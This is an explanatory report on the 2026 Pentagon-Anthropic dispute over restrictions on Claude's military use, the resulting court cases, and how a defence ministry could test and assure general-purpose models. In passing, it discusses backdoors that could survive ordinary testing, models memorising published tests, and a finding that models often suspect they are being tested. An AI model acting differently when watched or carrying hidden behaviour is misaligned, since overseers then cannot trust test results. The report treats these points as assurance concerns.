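On 27 February 2026, the day before the strikes on Iran began, Secretary Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would stop using Claude, the language model inside Maven, within six months. Claude's maker, Anthropic, had refused to let the armed forces use it for every lawful purpose. The company said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth accused it of seeking a veto over military operations. Neither side has published a test that would show whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

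### The contract and the excluded uses

The fullest public account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails, sworn statements and government records. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards of the same size.

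The Pentagon used a special version of Claude called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy extended this demand to every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

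Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that some uses of AI were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

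### The measures and the court rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove its products within 180 days.

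Negotiations continued briefly. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". After Anthropic sued on 9 March, Michael saw little chance of reviving the talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

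| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
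| Main reasons | The government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, given it no chance to respond, and had no basis for expecting sabotage | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk that the law covers |

The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April ruling undid the March injunction, but in August the San Francisco judge described the injunction as still in force.

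Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the September ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a longer account of Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. The case was still open in mid-November, according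 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the court does not appear to have decided by early December. Under the rulings so far, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider measures are unlawful.

### Who should decide how the armed forces use a model

Anthropic trained Claude and has seen failures that a customer may never encounter. In a January email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. Most people would want an engine maker to refuse to sell an engine for desert flying if it doubted the engine would work in a sandstorm. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier,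 so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the government from buying another model.

Michael himself accepts that suppliers have some responsibility. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he said in June that AI companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about how people could turn their models into weapons. He was talking about cyber weapons, however, not limits on the Pentagon.

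The government argues that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but the public has no such control over a company's executives. After the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). A practical concern is that a headquarters using models from four companies might have to follow four sets of private rules as well as the law of war. Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception, which a crew with one minute to respond to a missile could not do.

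The government has the stronger claim to decide which lawful operations its forces carry out, but that does not oblige every company to sell its product for all of them. The San Francisco judge noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier, so the two sides could have stopped doing business with each other.

Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Testing could reveal that problem, but it cannot establish how much surveillance a country should allow. Congress is better placed to settle that question than either side in the dispute, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some lawmakers want Congress to set rules.

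### What evidence either side had

Authority to use a model in a weapon does not make the model reliable. Anthropic based its claim about Claude's reliability on its own training and testing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the claim but no error rate, weapons trial or comparison with human operators. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on Claude's use put a lot of revenue at risk, which makes the claim more believable than a marketing claim. However, Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it might have refused even if the test results had been good.

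The claim is also too broad to test as it stands. "Lethal autonomous warfare" could mean choosing targets in a crowded city or shooting down missiles over open sea, and Claude might be much worse at one than the other.

Anthropic said that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the Pentagon did not dispute this. But those customers were using Claude for work other than deciding when to fire, so their praise is weak evidence that it could do that safely.

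techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for a British trade association, asserts that the US armed forces had no independent way to evaluate Claude. The court record contradicts this. Before any new Claude model enters service, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The article is right, though, that the two sides had no shared basis for resolving their disagreement.

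A joint trial could have provided one. For example, Claude could receive simulated radar and identification data on friendly, hostile and civilian aircraft and decide which to engage, while experienced crews worked through the same scenarios. The two sides would agree on a pass mark beforehand, and a government laboratory outside the negotiations would run the trial. By the earlier formula, showing fewer than one wrongful engagement in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent scenarios without an error. A computer could run these quickly, but writing 3,000 distinct scenarios would take much longer. Neither side appears to have run such a trial, or at least published one.

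Without that evidence, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to field the weapon, so the Pentagon would have to show that Claude worked, and Anthropic did not have to prove that it would fail. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so accepting "all lawful uses" would not have put Claude straight into a weapon under the existing rules. But the Barrier Removal Board might waive those rules, which gave Anthropic a reason to want protection in the contract as well. A compromise might have been to exclude autonomous weapons until a named version of Claude passed an agreed trial for a particular task.

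The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its model also needed evidence. It rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although Pentagon regulations assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government was still making a version of this argument in May, while trying to adopt Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

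In the San Francisco case, Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it. Government lawyers instead argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. This concern is technically reasonable, because a backdoor can survive ordinary testing, but it applies to any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The government's remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic in particular.

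The D.C. Circuit in Washington gave the Pentagon's judgement more weight. In April it was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during a war, and in September the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. That ruling is mainly about authority and does not establish that anyone had found a fault in Claude.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to assure

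The hypothetical vehicle detector has one task, and its makers can list the lighting, terrain and cameras they designed it for. Claude accepts almost any text, so an officer might use it both to summarise reports and to compare plans of attack. Testers can define an operational design domain for each of these uses, but not for the model as a whole, and good results on summaries are only weak evidence of how well it compares plans.

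The model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the software connected to it. A headquarters that used five standard prompts and four combinations of tools, such as a map, a database and a messaging system, would have 20 configurations. Showing an error rate below 1% in each would take 20 × 299 = 5,980 trials without a mistake. Pooling the configurations would take fewer trials, but a good average could hide one bad configuration, just as it could hide the detector's errors on ambulances.

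Tools matter even more when the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without a person directing each one. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the chance of completing them all correctly is

0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 82%

This assumes that errors are independent and that nothing catches them along the way. A test of single answers would produce a score of 99% and not reveal that nearly one task in five goes wrong.

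The name Claude can mislead a buyer, because test results for one version may be wrong for another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, which has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that cannot intervene.

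New versions require still more testing. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. Testers therefore know exactly when their evidence goes out of date, but all of it goes out of date at once. If the headquarters in the example adopted a new model every month, it would need nearly 72,000 trials a year. The January 2026 strategy's 30-day target for new models makes that pace more likely.

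The supplier holds the training data. If that data included a published test, the model may score well because it has learned the answers, and a buyer who cannot search the data may never find out. A system card helps only if the supplier discloses such overlaps in it. But Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not learn from Claude's mistakes in the field unless the Pentagon reported them.

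The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some of that year's models often suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour in a trial is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### What a defence ministry could do

A ministry cannot test every use of a general-purpose model, but it can approve a short list of uses and gather evidence for each. The table lists five measures and what is publicly known about them. The entries on Claude come from Anthropic's sworn evidence, which the Pentagon did not dispute.

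| Measure | What it would involve | Known practice |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific trials | Test the model with the prompts, tools and staff it will have in use | The Pentagon tests Claude on prompts that imitate its intended uses; Britain's AI Model Arena tests suppliers' models on defence tasks |
| Fixed versions | Run one named version until the ministry approves another | The Pentagon does this with Claude |
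| Retesting on update | Repeat the trials for every new version | The Pentagon evaluates each new Claude model before approving it; Britain's directive requires retesting |
| The ministry's own logs | Keep the prompt, documents, tool actions, output and version for each important use | Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, which Anthropic cannot see; no ministry is publicly known to keep the full set |
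| A tested substitute | Put a second company's model through the same trials in advance | The Pentagon has contracts with several companies; no ministry is publicly known to have tested a replacement this way |

The Pentagon therefore already does much of what the first three measures require, at least for Claude. The public record does not show how many trials it runs, what error rate it accepts or whether it has ever rejected a version. It is also unclear whether the tests cover the tools around the model. A fixed version of Claude can still behave differently after someone connects it to a new database, so the ministry should also repeat the relevant trials after such changes.

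Keeping logs would cost fairly little and would make the other measures more useful. Staff could turn real mistakes found in the logs into new test cases, which would resemble real use more closely than questions written in a laboratory. The ministry could also run last month's prompts through a new version of the model and have people examine the answers that changed. Classified logs would need protection, but the ministry could keep them on its own systems without showing them to the supplier.

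Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, yet both he and Trump allowed six months to replace Claude. Switching takes time because staff may have spent months adapting their prompts and tools to one model, and another with equally good general test scores may do worse until they adapt them again. A ministry could learn roughly how much performance it would lose in a sudden switch by giving a second model a small share of routine work each month and having people check the results. The estimate would be useful whether the supplier withdrew the first model or the ministry banned it.
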